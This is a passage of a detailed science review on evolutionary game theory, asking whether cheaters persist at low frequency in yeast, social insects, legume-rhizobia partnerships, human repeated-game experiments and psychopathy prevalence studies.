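*Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* finds a similar benefit in games without a known end. Mutation creates a variety of strategies, which makes universal defection less stable, and mixed communities of cooperators resist invasion better than uniform ones. A higher mutation rate can therefore increase the number of defectors in a population of tit for tat, by continually replacing the ones that selection removes, but reduce defection in a population that would otherwise be stuck without cooperation.

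## Do cheaters persist at low frequency in other organisms?

Biologists have measured cheating in yeast, in colonies of bees and wasps, and in the bacteria that live in the roots of peas and beans. Cheats survive alongside cooperators in all three, but yeast, whose cells do not retaliate, is the only one where cheats clearly do better than cooperators when scarce and worse when common.

### Yeast that share sugar

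Baker's yeast can live on sucrose (table sugar) by making invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into glucose and fructose. The reaction happens near the cell wall, and according to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* (2013), only about 1 per cent of the resulting sugar enters the cell that made the enzyme. The rest diffuses away and can feed any cell nearby. A cell without invertase therefore gets sugar without using energy to make the enzyme.

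In *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast* (2009), Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden mixed normal yeast, which produce invertase, with cheats that lacked the gene for it. Cheats spread when they were rare, and over a wide range of conditions producers did too. The rarity test requires both of these observations. Most mixtures converged on an equilibrium that included both strains.

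A rare cheat outgrows producers, so T is greater than R. A rare producer also outgrows cheats, because it keeps 1 per cent of the sugar it releases while the cheats around it have almost none, so S is greater than P. These inequalities give the payoff order of Chicken, which meets the coexistence rule.

*Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory* (2025) objects to calling this cooperation. The label led researchers to expect cheats to drive out producers, even though producers grow better than cheats when each strain lives alone on sucrose. The finding that the two strains coexist still holds, but the objection suggests that these yeast were never in a prisoner's dilemma.

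The producers also don't withhold sugar from cheats. Yeast makes less invertase when glucose is plentiful, so producers contribute most when they are surrounded by cheats and glucose is scarce, whereas players using tit for tat would contribute least when surrounded by cheats.

### How common the yeast cheats become

Gore and colleagues changed the equilibrium share of cheats by adding glucose or by making cooperation a greater burden on the producers. To increase the burden, they limited the supply of histidine, an amino acid that the producers could not make.

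A simplified model shows how much the share can vary. Suppose a fraction p of the cells are producers. Every cell gets 0.99p units of sugar, and each producer keeps another 0.01. If growth rises with the square root of the sugar a cell gets, and making invertase reduces growth by c, then:

- producers grow at √(0.99p + 0.01) − c
- cheats grow at √(0.99p).

A population of producers has enough sugar to grow at a rate of 1 before paying the cost. The equilibrium depends on c as follows:

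| Cost of making invertase (c) | Cheats' share at equilibrium |
| --- | --- |
| 0.005 or less | none |
| 0.0051 | 3% |
| 0.006 | 30% |
| 0.01 | 75% |
| 0.02 | 94% |
| 0.1 or more | 100% |

Both strains persist over a twentyfold range of costs, but cheats are rare only at the very bottom of that range. They become common once the cost slightly exceeds the value of the 1 per cent that producers keep.

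The four payoffs alone give the wrong share of cheats in the yeast model. With c at 0.01, T is 0.995, R is 0.99, S is 0.09 and P is 0. The formula for random pairs gives about 5 per cent cheats, but the true equilibrium is 75 per cent. The formula assumes payoffs change linearly with the mixture. In the model, the first few producers supply most of the growth that sugar can bring, so producers lose their advantage while they are still a minority.

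### Are there cheats in wild yeast?

The cheaters in these experiments came from a laboratory, so the results don't show whether natural populations contain any. Meadows (2010), in *The Upside of Slackers*, reported that about a tenth of yeast strains do not secrete invertase. But Bozdag and Greig (2014), in *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, tested 110 strains from natural habitats and found that all of them produced invertase.

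If a tenth of wild strains were cheats and the 110 strains were independent samples, the chance of finding none would be about one in 100,000. A much lower share is harder to rule out. If 1 per cent were cheats, the chance of finding none would be about one in three.

Bozdag and Greig found only three variants, all strains from sucrose-rich nectar that had extra copies of the gene and made more invertase than usual. They point out that invertase production may vary with how much sucrose is available locally, in which case a strain without the enzyme might simply come from a place with little sucrose.

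Such strains may not even harm the producers' population. Meadows describes work by Laurence Hurst and Ivana Gudelj that began with the finding that a mixture of producers and non-producers grew better than producers alone. As in some versions of Chicken, the population may do best with a few members that don't contribute.

### Yeast that hitch a ride

*Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* (Zorrilla González and Travisano, 2026) describes a more recent example in another species of yeast. One strain, called "snowflake", forms clusters of cells that sink four to five times as fast as single cells but grow more slowly. A second strain stays single-celled, and its cells sink quickly only if they attach to a cluster.

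Each day for 15 days, the researchers let the cultures settle for seven minutes and used only the yeast at the bottom to start the next culture. They diluted some cultures before settling so that single cells would encounter fewer clusters. The cheats declined at every density, but more slowly in denser cultures, where they were better at reaching the bottom. Cheats from the last day fared much like those from the first, so new mutations probably did not explain their survival.

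Zorrilla González and Travisano compare this to the snowdrift game and project that the cheats' decline would level off, with cheats keeping a higher share in denser cultures. They describe these projections as summaries of short-term trends rather than predictions of a long-run equilibrium. All their cultures started with the same mixture, and the cheats declined from there. To pass the rarity test, cheats would also have to increase when they start below the projected level, which the experiment didn't test.

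The cheats were not a small minority either. According to the fitted trend, raising the density from a quarter to full strength adds about 37 cheats for every snowflake cluster to the projected ratio. (A cluster contains many cells, so the ratio of cells is lower.)

A mixture can pass the rarity test without involving cheating. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* (2025) examined beneficial mutations from the early stages of a long-running evolution experiment with bacteria. The bacteria live on a limited supply of glucose, in conditions chosen to keep their interactions simple. The success of many mutants still depended on how common they were, and mutants that had an advantage when rare often had a disadvantage when common. Ordinary competition for food can produce this pattern. Researchers can attribute it to cheating only if they also show that one type benefits from something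 the other gives up some fitness to provide.

### Workers that lay eggs

The yeast in the experiments don't retaliate against cheaters, but bees and wasps do act against cheating. In many species, workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker that lays eggs puts its own reproduction ahead of work for the colony. The queen or other workers often destroy its eggs, which biologists call policing.

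Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006), in *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, compared the honeybee with nine species of wasp. They measured how effective policing was from the relative survival of eggs laid by workers and by queens. In one set of honeybee trials, 0.67 per cent of worker-laid eggs and 45 per cent of queen-laid eggs survived for a day. A worker's egg was therefore about 1.5 per cent as likely to survive as a queen's, which makes policing 98.5 per cent effective.

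To find out how many workers were laying, researchers dissected them and looked for developed eggs. Most species have a higher share of laying workers where policing is less effective:

| Species | Effectiveness of policing | Relatedness among workers | Laying workers, queen present | Laying workers, queen absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honeybee | 98% | 0.30 | 0.07% | 36% |
| Common wasp | 100% | 0.51 | 1.0% | 30% |
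| German wasp | 100% | 0.46 | 1.6% | 32% |
| European hornet | 98% | 0.68 | 2.8% | 12% |
| *Dolichovespula media* | 93% | 0.71 | 5.7% | 11% |
| *Dolichovespula norwegica* | 94% | 0.71 | 8.0% | 8% |
| *Vespula rufa* | 72% | 0.58 | 9.2% | 20% |
| *Dolichovespula sylvestris* | 92% | 0.68 | 9.3% | 14% |
| *Dolichovespula saxonica* | 87% | 0.62 | 12% | 12% |
| *Polistes chinensis* | 41% | 0.75 | 32% | 26% |

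In four of these species, policing is almost complete and fewer than 3 per cent of workers lay eggs. These colonies closely resemble the population in the popular claim, but the figures don't show why a few workers still lay.

Laying eggs may benefit workers when few of them do it. For example, laying workers might compete for the cells in which males develop, so each would do better when fewer workers lay. Wenseleers and Ratnieks did not test this, because they compared species that differ in policing. A test would require changing the share of laying workers within a species and counting how many sons each one raises.

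There is little evidence that workers benefit from laying eggs in the species with the most effective policing. In the common wasp, none of the 120 worker-laid eggs tested survived the trial, and genetic tests of adult males found no workers' sons. Yet 1 per cent of workers had developed eggs. Honeybee workers occasionally produce sons, and one study found 37 among 28,980 males. These numbers do not show whether laying benefits workers on average despite the low odds, or is a habit that selection has not completely removed.

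Many more workers lay eggs when the queen is gone. In the honeybee, the share that lay rises from fewer than one in a thousand to more than one in three within about a month. Most of these workers must have been able to lay all along. In Mealey's terms, they adjust to circumstances, so a mixture of inherited cheats and cooperators is a poor description of the colony.

### Policing and kinship

Wenseleers and Ratnieks concluded that policing is the main reason so few workers lay eggs in these species. Policing and laying were strongly correlated (−0.94), and the link remained after they accounted for some of the species being close relatives. But how closely workers are related to one another also differs between species, and this affects both policing and laying.

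When a queen is present, closely related workers lay more, the opposite of what we would expect if kinship alone restrained them. This is probably because policing tends to be weaker where workers are closely related. In colonies without a queen, where policing stops, closely related workers lay less. Kinship therefore seems to restrain laying directly but also to weaken the policing that restrains it further.

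Higher relatedness among workers weakens policing because of how these insects inherit their genes. A worker's relatedness to a son of the queen is 0.25, and its relatedness to another worker's son is half its relatedness to that worker. If workers are related by less than 0.5, as they can be when the queen has mated with many males, each worker is more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, so it benefits from destroying other workers' eggs. In a honeybee colony, a worker's relatedness is 0.25 to the queen's sons and 0.15 to other workers' sons.

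By this calculation, only honeybee and German wasp workers should police because of kinship. Hornet workers are more closely related to one another's sons, at 0.34, yet they remove nearly all worker-laid eggs. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* (2004) offers another explanation, that policing protects the colony's output, which falls when workers lay eggs. A summary of that research, *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004), concludes that workers police to make the colony more efficient and not purely because of kinship.

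An insect that destroys a worker's egg helps its own relatives, so policing is less vulnerable to the second-order free riders who wear down punishment in the earlier models. Policing also differs from tit for tat. Nestmates meet repeatedly, but they respond by destroying the egg, and need not remember which worker laid it or refuse to help that worker later.

### Bacteria in legume roots

The partnership between legumes and rhizobia comes closer to an exchange with retaliation. Rhizobia are soil bacteria that enter the roots of legumes such as peas and live in small swellings called nodules. They convert, or "fix", nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant supplies them with carbon. Fixing nitrogen takes energy, so a strain that fixes little could use the plant's carbon for its own growth instead.

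Peas let poor strains form nodules but later give less carbon to the nodules that supply less nitrogen. Biologists call this a sanction. As in tit for tat, the plant withholds a benefit from a partner that fails to return one, and the exchange lasts for weeks. Unlike a tit-for-tat player, the plant deals with many nodules at once and can compare them.

Chen, Raisin and colleagues (2025), in *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, tested whether plants respond to the service or to the strain. They grew some plants with bacteria that could not fix nitrogen. Others had normal bacteria but grew in air whose nitrogen the researchers had replaced with argon, so the bacteria had nothing to fix. In both cases the nodules were paler and more rounded than normal, and further tests found signs of reduced cooperation and active defence. The plants thus treated normal bacteria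 as cheats when they stopped delivering. (Both groups of plants also grew more nodules than usual, which may partly offset the loss to the bacteria.)

The most direct evidence on rarity comes from Underwood and Poole (2026), in *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential*. They gave peas two strains in ratios from 1:9 to 9:1. The strains were almost genetically identical, but one fixed about 43 per cent as much nitrogen as the other. After 28 days, they measured the largest nodules of each strain, because nodule size reflects how much carbon the plant supplies.

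The poor strain's nodules were smallest when it occupied few of the nodules on a plant. As its share increased, its nodules grew almost as large as the good strain's, which didn't change significantly in size. A plant with few good nodules probably needs the rest too much to cut them off.

This is positive frequency-dependent selection, the opposite of what the popular claim requires. A cheat faces the full sanction when it is rare but largely escapes it when it is common. On this measure the poor strain never did better than the good one, but if it had some other advantage, such as surviving better in soil, there could be a threshold frequency above which it spreads and below which it declines.

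In another experiment, Underwood and Poole divided each plant's roots between two pots. The poor strain's nodules were just as small when the good strain was in the other pot, so poor strains can't avoid this effect by clustering together on one part of the root. The plants also detected fairly small differences. One strain fixed 67 per cent as much nitrogen as the best strain, and another fixed 43 per cent as much. The 67 per cent strain formed smaller nodules next to the best strain, but not next to the 43 per cent strain.

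Nodule size is only an indirect measure of how well the bacteria reproduce. In peas, the bacteria that fix nitrogen change permanently and can't return to the soil, so only the unchanged bacteria in the same nodule can leave descendants there. *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia* (Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues, 2026) found that after 28 days, sanctioned nodules had fewer nitrogen-fixing bacteria than other nodules but about as many unchanged ones, although these were smaller. Earlier work found that the number of living bacteria in sanctioned nodules fell sharply by day 56. How much cheating reduces the bacteria's reproduction may therefore depend on how long the plant lives.

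### Why poor partners remain

Sanctions have not eliminated poor strains, which *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* (Westhoek, Field and colleagues, 2017) describes as common in at least some places. Biologists have proposed several explanations, most of which do not require cheats to benefit from being rare.

The simplest explanation is mutation. Chen and colleagues note that a single bacterium can have many millions of descendants in a nodule within weeks, so there is ample opportunity for mutations that disable nitrogen fixation. Mutation could then produce cheats as fast as selection removes them, a mutation-selection balance. This would explain why a few cheats are always present, but not why poor strains are common in some soils.

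Underwood and Poole suggest that poor strains persist because plants relax their sanctions when those strains fill most of the nodules. This fits places where poor strains are already common, but it doesn't explain how they became common, since a new strain starts out rare and so faces the strongest sanctions.

A rare cheating strain might avoid sanctions by sharing a nodule with a strain that provides more nitrogen. More than a fifth of nodules can contain several strains. Underwood and colleagues found that peas treated both strains in a mixed nodule alike, but sanctioned the whole nodule when it produced too little nitrogen. Sharing would therefore do little to protect cheats that made up a significant part of the nodule. Cheats that made up only a small part might go unpunished, which would give them an advantage when rare, but the researchers did not vary the cheats' share within nodules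 to test this. Some studies of other legumes have found that plants can sanction the less productive strain's part of a mixed nodule separately.

*An evolutionary perspective on increasing net benefits to crops from symbiotic microbes* (2022) stresses that rhizobia face selection both in plants and in soil. Nodules can strongly affect the soil population because the bacteria they release can increase it up to 200-fold. In one study, a strain that occupied only 7 per cent of nodules became ten times as abundant in the soil when the plants died back naturally as when farmers removed them first. But a strain that is a poor partner could still persist if it survives well between hosts.

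Plants may also be unable to sanction poor rhizobia consistently. *Managing Friends and Foes* (2024) reports a trade-off between sanctioning them in mixed nodules and defending against enemies. If plants under attack sanction less effectively, poor strains could survive on them even when they would be outcompeted on other plants.

It is also unclear whether plants actively punish poor strains, according to *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis* (2020). Nodules that fix more nitrogen use more energy, so they might draw in more carbon without the plant comparing them. Underwood and Poole reject this explanation as inconsistent with earlier experiments. They add that such a system could reward a strain that spent its energy on reproducing instead of fixing nitrogen.

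### A new model of selective cooperation

In *Emergence of cooperation due to opponent-specific responses in Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), Alexandre Morozov and Alexander Feigel modelled individuals that could cooperate with some opponents and defect against others. They found that high levels of cooperation could evolve without kinship, fixed neighbours or explicit rules for returning favours, as long as individuals met repeatedly and could recognise one another.

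In Nautilus' *Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All?* (2026), Morozov said that one group takes over and the population stays stable until a new mutant outcompetes the dominant group. After a chaotic transition, another group takes its place. *Cooperation Beats Selfishness More Often Than Scientists Thought* (Steigman, 2026) shows two simulated populations over 2,000 generations. One reached almost complete cooperation and stayed there, while the other collapsed into defection.

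Neither pattern is a stable minority of cheaters. The model has no separate class of cheaters, because the same individual may cooperate with its own group and defect against another. It shows what could happen in organisms that recognise their opponents, but Morozov and Feigel did not measure any real organisms. Cheaters do not always win repeated games with retaliation, although Morozov told Nautilus that they always win in the standard prisoner's dilemma.

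### Which cases pass the rarity test?

| Case | Repeated interaction? | Response to cheating | Cheats' share | Do cheats do better when rare? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yeast that share sugar | no lasting partners | none | depends on cost and glucose | yes |
| Yeast that attach to clusters | no lasting partners | none | high, by count | not shown |
| Laying workers | yes, within the colony | nestmates destroy the eggs | 0.07% to 32% | not tested |
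| Poor strains of rhizobia | yes, for weeks | the plant supplies less carbon | common in some places | no, sanctions are strongest when they are rare |

Of these cases, negative frequency-dependent selection has been shown only in the sugar-sharing yeast, whose cheats can be common as well as rare. Honeybees and some wasps have the low share of cheats that the popular claim describes, but the evidence shows only that egg-laying by workers persists despite policing. Peas have the response to cheating that most resembles retaliation, and it puts rare cheats at a disadvantage, as retaliation does in the model of tit for tat and always defect.

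## How many people keep defecting in repeated games?

In laboratory experiments, people play much the same game as Axelrod's programs did. Typically about one in seven experienced players always defects, even in conditions that favour cooperation. These defectors mostly earn less than the cooperators around them, so they do not look like the minority in a stable mixed equilibrium.

### What experience does

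In most of these experiments, a computer decides after each round whether a pair plays another, which happens with a known probability w. When the game ends, everyone gets a new partner and starts again. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had 266 students each play between 23 and 77 of these games for money. T was 50 points, P was 25 and S was 12. R was 32, 40 or 48 and w was 1/2 or 3/4, making six versions of the game, and each student played only one version.

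By the formula derived earlier, (T − R)/(T − P), retaliation can deter persistent defectors only if w is at least 0.72 when R is 32, 0.4 when R is 40 and 0.08 when R is 48. When w was 1/2 and R was 32, which fails this condition, first-round cooperation fell from 29 per cent to about 5 per cent as students gained experience. In the version most favourable to cooperation, with w at 3/4 and R at 48, students cooperated in the first round of 57 per cent of their first games and 85 per cent of all their games.

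Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found the same divergence in pooled data from 15 papers and 2,415 people. For one set of payoffs, they estimated that between the first game and the fifteenth, first-round cooperation falls from 49 to 20 per cent when w is about 0.1 and rises from 62 to 81 per cent when w is about 0.9.

### Inferring strategies from choices

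Cooperation rates don't show how many people always defect, because a tit-for-tat player also defects against a defector. Researchers also can't read a strategy directly from a few moves. Two people who cooperate in every round might each be using always cooperate, tit for tat or grim trigger, because these strategies differ only in how they respond to a defection.

Researchers usually start with a list of candidate strategies and assume that each person follows one of them but sometimes makes a mistake. They calculate how probable each person's moves would be under each strategy, given the partners' moves. They then find the mix of strategies and the error rate that make all the observed choices most probable.

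Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, applied this method to the later games of the 2011 experiment, with eleven candidate strategies:

| w | R | Always defect | Tit for tat | Grim trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 32 | 91% | 7% | 0% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 76% | 6% | 0% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 49% | 24% | 0% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 66% | 23% | 0% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 11% | 21% | 4% |
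| 3/4 | 48 | 0% | 55% | 20% |

Most of the remaining players used variants of tit for tat that punish for longer or wait for a second defection. If a popular strategy is missing from the list, the method assigns its users to the nearest listed strategy. This affects the estimates for retaliators more than those for defectors. The original analysis, with only six candidate strategies, put grim trigger at 27 per cent in the fifth version instead of 4 per cent, but its estimates for always defect were all within four percentage points of those in the table.

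The zero in the last row does not rule out a very small minority who always defect. Only 44 students played that version, and if 2 per cent of people always defected, a sample of that size would have a 41 per cent chance of including none of them. Fudenberg and colleagues also warn, based on tests on simulated data, that their estimates could miss strategies used by fewer than 5 per cent of players.

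### Asking people for their strategies

Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by asking people to design a strategy that then plays for them. Dal Bó and Frechette, in *Strategy choice in the infinitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, did this and found that asking barely changed how people behaved. Their survey gives the shares:

| w | R | Always defect | Tit for tat | Grim trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
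| 1/2 | 32 | 53% | 5% | 6% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 25% | 19% | 36% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 47% | 10% | 10% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 12% | 30% | 35% |
| 0.9 | 32 | 14% | 39% | 17% |
| 0.95 | 32 | 22% | 25% | 6% |

Longer relationships reduce always defect here too, but do not remove it. (The rise at 0.95 may mean little. That version had 36 players, who completed only about seven games each, compared with 168 players and about 21 games at 0.9.)

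The survey lists nine sets of estimates, from both methods, in which w was at least 3/4 and grim trigger would earn more than always defect against a partner equally likely to use either strategy. The share of people who always defected ranged from 0 to 30 per cent, with a median of 14 per cent. The median is well above the 2 to 5 per cent that people usually imagine for a small minority of cheaters.

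Some defection may also come from people who randomise. Romero and Rosokha (2023) let players submit strategies that cooperate with some probability, and most players did. Their strategies became less random over time and moved towards tit for tat, grim trigger and always defect.

### When moves go wrong

In the experiments described so far, every defection was deliberate. Fudenberg and colleagues had 384 people play games averaging eight rounds. In most of the games, each intended move had a one in eight chance of being reversed. Players could see what their partner did but not what they had intended. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner received 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times that amount, depending on the version.

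Players were much more lenient when moves sometimes went wrong. When the benefit of cooperation was highest, they kept cooperating after a partner's first defection 66 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent when moves never went wrong. Many waited for two or three defections before retaliating. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists one successful repeat of the study, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016.

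Even so, between 14 and 29 per cent of players always defected in the four versions with this error rate. With the highest benefit, the share was 23 per cent, compared with 5 per cent when one move in sixteen went wrong and 7 per cent when none did. The 5 and 7 per cent shares are the closest these experiments came to a small minority of defectors, though each represents only three or four people.

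### Paying to punish

Group games are a different test, because a cooperator who stops contributing hurts the other cooperators as well as the free rider. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, put people in groups of four for ten periods. In each period, everyone received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a shared project, which paid each member 0.4 tokens for every token contributed. If all four contributed everything, each earned 32 tokens. If one contributed nothing and the other three contributed everything, the free rider earned 44 tokens and the others earned 24 each.

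The same people also played ten periods in which they could see what the others in their group had contributed and pay to punish them. Each punishment point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for that period. The first point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30. If each of the three contributors spent 1 token to punish the free rider, the free rider would keep 30.8 tokens, slightly less than from contributing.

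Some groups stayed together for all ten periods, while others had new members each time. Everyone knew which period was the last, so punishing someone in that period could not benefit the punisher later. People who cared only about money would therefore leave punishment to others, as second-order free riders do, and contribute nothing.

Without punishment, contributions fell very low, and between 53 and 75 per cent of people contributed nothing in the final period. With punishment, average contributions were between 50 and 95 per cent of the endowment. In groups that stayed together, 82.5 per cent of people contributed everything in the final period. The other 17.5 per cent, or seven people out of 40, contributed less, but they were not necessarily all free riders.

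Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) concluded in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Good Experiments* that contributions in public good games decline because many people want to contribute somewhat less than others do. If so, much of the cheating in these games consists of small shortfalls by many people rather than a few people never contributing.

Punishment does not always help. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter later ran a similar experiment with students in 16 cities around the world. In some cities, people often punished members who had contributed at least as much as they had, and contributions there tended to be lower. The counter-punishers in Wolff's model also undermine cooperation by retaliating when punished. In repeated games between pairs, the option of costly punishment can increase cooperation without increasing average earnings,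 and the people who earn most tend not to use it.

### A tipping point mistaken for a minority

In a theoretical paper, *The Effect of Punishment and Reward on Cooperation in a Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kangas (2023) concluded that penalties on the payoff T can greatly reduce defection but never eliminate it. The model includes only two strategies, tit for tat and always defect. In its main example, T is 8, R is 6, P is 4, S is 2 and w is 3/4.

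Without a penalty, tit for tat and defection earn the same when a third of the population plays tit for tat. That share falls to 20 per cent if the penalty halves T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and to 14 per cent if it removes T entirely. Cooperation takes over when tit for tat's share is above these levels, so with T halved, a population that starts with 21 per cent tit for tat will lose all its defectors. Kangas mistakenly interprets the 20 and 14 per cent figures as the shares of defectors that remain, although the paper itself describes the equilibrium as unstable.

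The penalty applies only when a defector exploits a cooperator, so it cannot help a lone retaliator in a population where everyone defects. A penalty of more than 2 points a game on anyone who always defects would let retaliators spread from any starting share.

### Do the remaining defectors earn as much?

In a stable mixed equilibrium, defectors would earn as much as cooperators. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated how many points each strategy would earn per game against the mixture of strategies that people were using:

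| Benefit divided by cost | Share who always defect | Points for always defect | Points for the best cooperative strategy in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 29% | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 17% | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| 2.5 | 14% | 11.3 | 14.7 |
| 4 | 23% | 21.0 | 29.7 |

Always defect was the best choice with the lowest benefit, where it is also the only equilibrium. With the two highest benefits, defectors earned 23 and 29 per cent less than the best cooperators. The actual earnings of the people classified as defectors followed the same pattern.

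Defectors and cooperators earned nearly the same only when the benefit of cooperation was twice its cost. That could be a stable mixture, but equal earnings can also mark a tipping point, and nobody varied the share of defectors to find out which it was. Fudenberg and colleagues considered a mixture in which all strategies earn the same and rejected it as a poor approximation to their results.

Against the five strategies that people submitted most often when w was 0.9 and R was 32, always defect would average about 274 points a game and tit for tat about 304. The gap would widen if defectors became rarer, because against tit for tat alone, always defect would earn 275 points and tit for tat 320.

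Players' responses to one another are also evidence against a stable mixture, which requires people to defect more when cooperators become more common. In the pooled data, people whose last partner had opened by cooperating were 12 percentage points more likely to open the next game by cooperating.

Groups behaved as if they had a tipping point. In the 2011 experiment, when w was 3/4 and R was 48, grim trigger earned more than always defect if at least 16 per cent of the other players used it. When R was 32, this threshold was 81 per cent. In versions where cooperation could be an equilibrium, first-round cooperation rose from 47 to 71 per cent as players gained experience if the threshold was below one-half, and fell from 31 to 22 per cent if it was above.

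Many players in the games with errors were lenient, so a rare cheat could have profited by defecting once at the start and then playing a lenient strategy. In the three versions with higher benefits, this would have earned more than any strategy in use, by less than 1 per cent in two versions and about 5 per cent in the third. Such cheats resemble the suspicious players who could exploit tit for two tats in the earlier model, but almost nobody in the experiment played this way. The players who did keep defecting used a strategy that lost them money when cooperation was most valuable.

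### Why do they continue?

These experiments don't remove people who earn less. A defector who loses 29 per cent of the possible earnings still plays in every game until the session ends, much as the weak entries did in Axelrod's tournaments. Defectors can therefore persist even if no equilibrium sustains them, as long as they don't change their minds.

In experiments where teams discussed their moves, always defect was the most common plan at first, but more than half of the teams that began with it later switched to a more cooperative plan, and few switched back. Dal Bó and Fréchette fitted a learning model to each player in the 2011 experiment and used it to simulate 1,000 games. With R at 48, cooperation reached nearly 100 per cent when w was 3/4 but stayed around 40 per cent when w was 1/2. Learning may therefore remove the last defectors when conditions are very favourable to cooperation,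 but more time would not always be enough.

In the three versions of the game that had errors and where cooperation could be an equilibrium, between 9 and 16 per cent of people defected in more than 85 per cent of their rounds. Unlike other players, they were no more likely to cooperate after meeting a partner who cooperated. Because they rarely cooperated themselves, they had little chance to learn how their partners would treat a cooperator. Errors made learning even harder, because a partner's cooperative move could have been an accident.

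Pessimism can make always defecting reasonable. With w at 0.9 and R at 32, it is the better choice for someone who expects fewer than 22 per cent of partners to retaliate and the rest to defect. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* asked players what they expected their partners to do and found that people who used different strategies held different beliefs, and that most strategies made sense given those beliefs. Pessimism could therefore explain why some individuals defect, although players overall tended to underestimate how many others used less cooperative strategies.

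Carelessness explains less of the defection. In the games with a one-in-eight error rate, the estimates imply that players also departed from their own strategies on roughly one move in ten. These slips add to the number of defections, but they can't make a cooperator defect almost every time.

It is also hard to predict who will defect. The 2016 survey found no robust evidence that altruism, patience, risk aversion, gender, intelligence or personality traits systematically affect cooperation when it can be an equilibrium. In one experiment it describes, however, groups with high scores on an intelligence test learned to cooperate in long relationships, while groups with lower scores did not. A person's first move was a better predictor, as people who opened their first game by cooperating were 29 percentage points more likely to open later games the same way.

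## Does the theory explain how common psychopathy is?

Mealey's hypothesis about sociopaths is the best-known claim that selection maintains a small class of human cheaters. Prevalence figures fit its predictions loosely, and the evidence on reproduction is mixed. The genetic evidence fits a continuous trait better than a separate type of person.

### Two kinds of sociopath

Mealey argued that people benefit from faking the emotional signs of cooperation as long as few others do it. She calls the people who fill this niche primary sociopaths. In her account, many genes combine to give them a nervous system that responds weakly to punishment and to other people's feelings, so an ordinary upbringing doesn't teach them guilt or empathy. They cheat for most of their lives and in all kinds of situations. Mealey expected them to make up about the same small share of every society and to come from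 every social class.

Secondary sociopaths have normal emotions and a weaker genetic predisposition. They turn to cheating mainly because of a bad childhood or social disadvantage, so their numbers rise and fall with those conditions. Mealey argued that genes alone could not produce such changes, because gene frequencies shift too slowly.

Because the hypothesis separates primary from secondary sociopaths, it can explain why antisocial behaviour occurs everywhere yet varies so much. It also accounts for why women's rates are closer to men's where sociopathy is more common overall. Mealey suggests that male hormones activate many of the genes behind primary sociopathy, so the gap between the sexes should narrow when secondary sociopaths make up more of the total.

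Mealey accepted that cheaters cannot keep exploiting the same people. In her account, primary sociopaths move on to new victims once they become known as cheaters, which lets them escape the retaliation that eliminates persistent defectors in long relationships. This alone doesn't explain why they stay rare, because they would keep spreading if moving on always gave them an advantage. Her hypothesis therefore also depends on people becoming warier as cheating becomes more common, until cheaters lose that advantage.

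### How common is it?

Mealey's figures of 3 to 4 per cent of men and less than 1 per cent of women are for sociopaths in a broad sense, which includes psychopaths and people with antisocial personality disorder. *Differentiating Antisocial Personality Disorder, Psychopathy, and Sociopathy* (Walsh and Wu, 2008) treats the three as separate but overlapping categories. Psychopaths have muted social emotions and may form a distinct class produced by frequency-dependent selection. Sociopaths, like Mealey's secondary class, are mainly products of a harsh environment. Antisocial personality disorder is a legal and clinical label that can apply to either.

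The best current estimates are for psychopathy. Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, combined 16 samples with a total of 11,497 people:

| What researchers counted | Estimated share |
| --- | --- |
| Psychopathy, all tests | 4.5% |
| Psychopathy, standard clinical checklist | 1.2% |
| Psychopathy, other tests | 5.4% |
| Psychopathy in men (fewer studies) | 7.9% |
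| Psychopathy in women (fewer studies) | 2.9% |

The 2 per cent that Colman and Wilson's model matched was an estimate of the prevalence of antisocial personality disorder, not of psychopathy.

All of these shares are fairly low, as the hypothesis requires, but they depend heavily on the test. The shares in individual samples ranged from 0 to 21 per cent. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (2022) also stresses how much estimates depend on the way psychopathy is defined and measured.

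Clinicians using the standard test, the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, rate 20 traits from an interview and case records. The maximum score is 40, and 30 is the usual cut-off for psychopathy, though some countries use 25. *Is it good to be bad?* (2022), a review of the evolutionary evidence by Ene, Wong and Salali, explains that most researchers now regard psychopathy as a continuum, with no natural gap between psychopaths and everyone else.

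If psychopathy is a matter of degree, its prevalence depends on where researchers draw the line. Suppose psychopathic tendencies follow a bell curve and the cut-off picks out the top 1 per cent. Lowering the cut-off by half a standard deviation would raise the prevalence to 3.4 per cent without any change in the population. In a game-theoretic model, by contrast, the share of defectors is the proportion of players who use a distinct strategy.

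None of these estimates separates primary from secondary sociopaths either. Mealey predicted a constant share only for primary sociopaths, so researchers cannot test the prediction with a survey total unless they can tell the two types apart.

### Are rates similar across societies?

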